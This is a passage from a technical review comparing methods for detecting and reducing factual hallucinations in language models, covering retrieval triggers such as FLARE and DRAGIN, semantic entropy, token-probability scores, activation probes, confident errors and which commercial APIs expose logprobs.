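The 47.5% figure comes from a 2022 model writing from memory about well-documented topics. Newer models with web search make far fewer errors on that kind of text. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* chart for GPT-5, released in August 2025, the version that reasons before answering has an error rate of 1.0% on FActScore. EVER's best score of 95.8 leaves 4.2% of facts unsupported, although the two teams may have scored the texts differently. Ordinary use is harder than writing biographies. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of claims from the same GPT-5 version are incorrect, compared with 12.9% from the older GPT-4o.

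Models still make many errors on harder questions. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested, had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search and about 60% without. These figures are not comparable with the 47.5%, because the researchers chose niche subjects to make the test hard and counted true claims with bad citations as hallucinations.

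In one type of error in HalluHard, the model cites a real and relevant paper but gets a detail of its contents wrong. Such errors would be difficult to catch with a check based on short search extracts. In one case, a model described a set of test questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper it cited emphasises that the answers should not change over time. Fan and colleagues therefore had their automatic judge retrieve the full text of sources, including PDFs. On whether a source supported a claim, the judge agreed with human labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an earlier checker that reads only extracts.

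Models have improved again since that test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations where users had flagged a mistake.

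## How later uncertainty-based detectors compare

Varshney and colleagues use a confidence score to choose which concepts to check, but the score only moderately predicts which ones are false. Other researchers have looked for better signs of a model's uncertainty, and some run a search whenever the model is uncertain, without first checking whether the sentence is wrong.

### Searching whenever the model is unsure

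Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called FLARE in May 2023, two months before "A Stitch in Time Saves Nine", and tested it on the same GPT-3.5 model. FLARE also works sentence by sentence:

1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token in the draft reaches a threshold probability, the draft stands.
3. If any token falls below the threshold, the system searches, using the draft to form the query.
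4. The model writes the sentence again with the search results in its prompt.

FLARE decides whether to rewrite a sentence using the minimum token probability across the whole sentence, not just its key concepts. Unlike Varshney and colleagues' procedure, it has no validation step, so it rewrites even a correct draft that contains an unlikely word, and it never checks the new version. However, it can handle a doubtful sentence in as few as two model calls, compared with at least four for theirs.

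If a model wrongly writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may bring up misleading pages. Jiang and colleagues therefore delete the low-probability tokens from the query, or have a model write a question such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of two-step questions, deleting those tokens raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%. Varshney and colleagues' yes/no questions contain the suspect detail, so they may also bring up misleading pages, though the effect on 2WikiMultihopQA was small.

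FLARE scored 51.0% on those questions, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start and 28.2% for no search. It helped much less with open-ended writing. On WikiAsp, where the model summarises a topic from the web, the factual consistency score rose from 52.4 with a single search to 53.4 with FLARE. Of the four tasks, WikiAsp is the closest to writing an encyclopaedic article.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the threshold. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped rising once FLARE searched for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no commonsense questions, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than 50% of them. This is good evidence that some kind of confidence filter helps, at least when every search leads to a rewrite.

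Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, changed the trigger. They give each token i the score

Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

where Hᵢ is the entropy at that position, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. The second factor, aᵢ, is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to token i, and so reflects its influence on the following text. The third, sᵢ, is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others, which does some of the work of picking out key concepts without an extra model call. However, only someone who runs the model can read its attention weights, so DRAGIN would not have worked with GPT-3.5.

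Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested whether such designs beat a plain uncertainty score. They compared 35 methods on 500 questions from each of six datasets, all with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. One of the plain scores is the highest entropy of any token in the model's answer, which is closely related to the minimum token probability. The last two rows of the table are averages over the six datasets.

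| | No search | Always one search | FLARE | DRAGIN | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 23.8% | 29.8% | 31.2% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.6% | 37.6% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 10.0% |
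| Model calls per question | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Searches per question | 0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The plain score matched or beat FLARE on every dataset except 2WikiMultihopQA, with about half as many model calls. But on four of the six datasets it triggered a search for at least 95% of questions, which is nearly the same as always searching. It was most useful on TriviaQA, where always searching lowered accuracy. It searched for 22% of questions on that dataset and reached 65.0% accuracy.

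DRAGIN did best on the last three datasets in the table, which need several steps of reasoning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that its trigger poorly predicted whether the model could have answered without searching, so the gains probably came from searching several times rather than from searching at the right moments.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an attempt to separate doubt about a fact from doubt about its wording. The system has the model answer the same question several times with some randomness. A second model then compares the answers and groups those that imply each other, so that "doctor" and "physician" count as one answer. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

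−Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose a model generates ten answers to the question of where Rick Mahler was born. If six mean Austin, three mean Jupiter and one means San Diego, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten mean Austin, however they are worded, it is zero.

This method takes too much computation to be a good way of choosing which concepts to check on the web. An average sentence has 3.27 key concepts, so generating ten answers for each means about 33 answers, whereas checking every concept on the web takes 8.5 model calls and 3.3 searches.

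For short answers, the extra samples may also be unnecessary. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) used only the entropy at the first meaningful token of a single answer. They compared this with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning with the main answer, testing three small open models on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. First-token entropy had an average ROC AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the ten-sample measure. ROC AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. These figures are not comparable with the precision-recall AUC of 0.623 for Varshney and colleagues' score.

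The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the methods as matching. Their result supports Varshney and colleagues' "Joe Biden" example, since most of the uncertainty was already detectable at the first token.

### Patterns in the token probabilities

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, made a small change to the minimum score. They average the probabilities of every three consecutive tokens and take the lowest average, to avoid false alarms from a single rare but correct word. In one of their examples, a correct answer begins with "Article 102", but the model gave the word "Article" a low probability.

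Averaging can also hide uncertainty about a single token. If "Joe" has a probability of 0.30 and the next two tokens have 0.99 each, the average is 0.76. Three tokens at 0.60 each would look more suspicious because their average is lower, but the minimum score would rank "Joe" as the greater risk.

Qiao and colleagues compared windows of one and three tokens on four question sets with four open models. With a one-token window, the score is the minimum token probability over the whole answer. The longer window had the higher ROC AUC in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but the average gain was only about 0.02. Varshney and colleagues' method already leaves out many irrelevant words by scoring only key concepts, so it would probably gain even less from a longer window.

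*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a network to recognise patterns of uncertainty. For each token, the network receives the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its 19 most likely alternatives, along with five summary statistics, such as the chosen token's rank. The network has 5 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It processes the whole sequence forwards and backwards and outputs a single probability that the response contains a hallucination.

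Shapiro and colleagues put Varshney and colleagues' score among the "aggregate-statistics" methods, which reduce a response to one number and lose the order in which confidence rises and falls. In their tests, simple classifiers given only summary statistics reached a macro-F1 of at most 0.43, against 0.67 for HALT. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over hallucinated and faithful responses.) The order of the probabilities therefore appears to carry information. But most of the individual statistics they tested average over a whole response, and none is the minimum over key concepts.

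HALT in its present form also cannot replace Varshney and colleagues' filter, because it needs the finished response and does not show which phrase to check. Shapiro and colleagues list detecting hallucinations during generation and locating errors as future work. HALT also needs a separate version for each language model. The score of the detector trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when they gave it Qwen's.

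### Probes on the model's internal activations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them.

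To get training data, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough evidence. Like Varshney and colleagues, they counted entities without enough evidence as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities.

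The simpler kind, a linear probe, turns the activations hᵢ of token i, taken from a layer near the end of the model, into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A LoRA probe also trains small additions to the earlier layers. It detects more hallucinations but can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend penalising such changes during training. Both kinds of probe run while the model generates text and add almost no computation.

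Each entity gets the score of its most suspicious token. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found each token, so under this rule it ranks entities by their least likely token. The method in the perplexity row below therefore seems very close to Varshney and colleagues' minimum score. All results are for Llama-3.3-70B, and the last column gives recall on LongFact when the detector flags 10% of the correct entities.

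| | LongFact, long answers (ROC AUC) | HealthBench, long medical answers (ROC AUC) | TriviaQA, short answers (ROC AUC) | MATH, worked solutions (ROC AUC) | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 65% |
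| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 72% |

The uncertainty scores work reasonably well on short answers but much less well on long ones. Gabriel and Wang, Qiao and colleagues, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues all used short questions, so their scores would probably do worse on an article. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

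If 200 of 1,000 entities are false, then at a 10% false positive rate, perplexity and the LoRA probe would each wrongly flag 80 true entities. Perplexity would catch about 60 of the false ones, and the probe about 145. The probe would be a much better filter for web searches, but it would still miss more than a quarter of the false entities. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more true ones.

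Obeso and colleagues used their probes to make the model abandon an answer as soon as a token looked too suspicious, and did not combine them with search. Cutting hallucinations by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for practical deployment. The probes also target single entities, so they can miss a false link between two real ones, such as when the model credits a real person with founding a company that someone else founded.

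### Errors without doubt

An uncertainty signal can only reveal errors the model is uncertain about. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors go undetected for this reason. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions, repeating each with different wordings, instructions and settings. They then sorted the questions that a model had first answered wrongly into three groups: those it got right in at least one variant, those it never got right but for which it sometimes said it didn't know, and those it answered wrongly and confidently every time.

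Persistent confident errors initially made up 36% of the wrong answers, but fell to 4% when one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know". Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of these remaining errors, although the rate varied widely. They also missed 35.9% of the errors that some rewording could correct, a far larger group. Weighted by the size of the two groups, the detectors missed about 37% of all confident errors. Methods that read the model's internal state caught more of the persistent errors than methods that relied on signs of doubt in its wording, which fits Obeso and colleagues' results.

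False information in the prompt can also lead models to give wrong answers with low measured uncertainty. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three open models questions with no passage, a correct passage, or one they had rewritten to mislead. With the misleading passage, the models gave wrong answers to many questions that they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their measured uncertainty stayed low.

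This is a problem for any method that writes from search results, because a wrong source cannot be detected from token probabilities. The same problem may arise when one false sentence in an article leads to another. The model may write the second with high confidence, and the filter will not flag it. This is conjecture, because Zhou and colleagues tested supplied passages and not a model's own earlier sentences.

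The opposite problem, in which the model is unsure how to word a correct fact, is less serious because it usually leads only to an unnecessary check. It also may not be the main weakness of uncertainty scores on long text. Semantic entropy discounts differences in wording, but its ROC AUC on LongFact was no higher than that of perplexity. However, the version adapted to long answers may work less well than the original.

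Validation does not depend on the model's confidence score, which is the best reply to the problem of confident errors. A system can check every concept, as EVER does, and search results can contradict a claim however sure the model was of it. But the filter was meant to reduce the number of checks, and checking every concept loses that benefit. A probe that chose the concepts better could recover part of it.

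### Which models reveal token probabilities

The filter needs token probabilities, which programming interfaces usually provide as logarithms called "logprobs". Anyone running an open model can read them directly, but commercial models provide them less consistently. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but reports getting some from GPT-5.1. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer got logprobs from both models by turning reasoning off, but lost them again when requesting output in a fixed format.

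Google's models show a similar pattern. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that logprobs stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, forum user J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' reports, not official lists, and they cover no models newer than GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

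A developer without logprobs can pass the text through an open model and use that model's signals instead of checking every concept. Obeso and colleagues found that applying probes to text from a different model lowered ROC AUC by only about 0.02 to 0.04. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones, perhaps because a small model lacks the information needed to identify what a larger one gets right.
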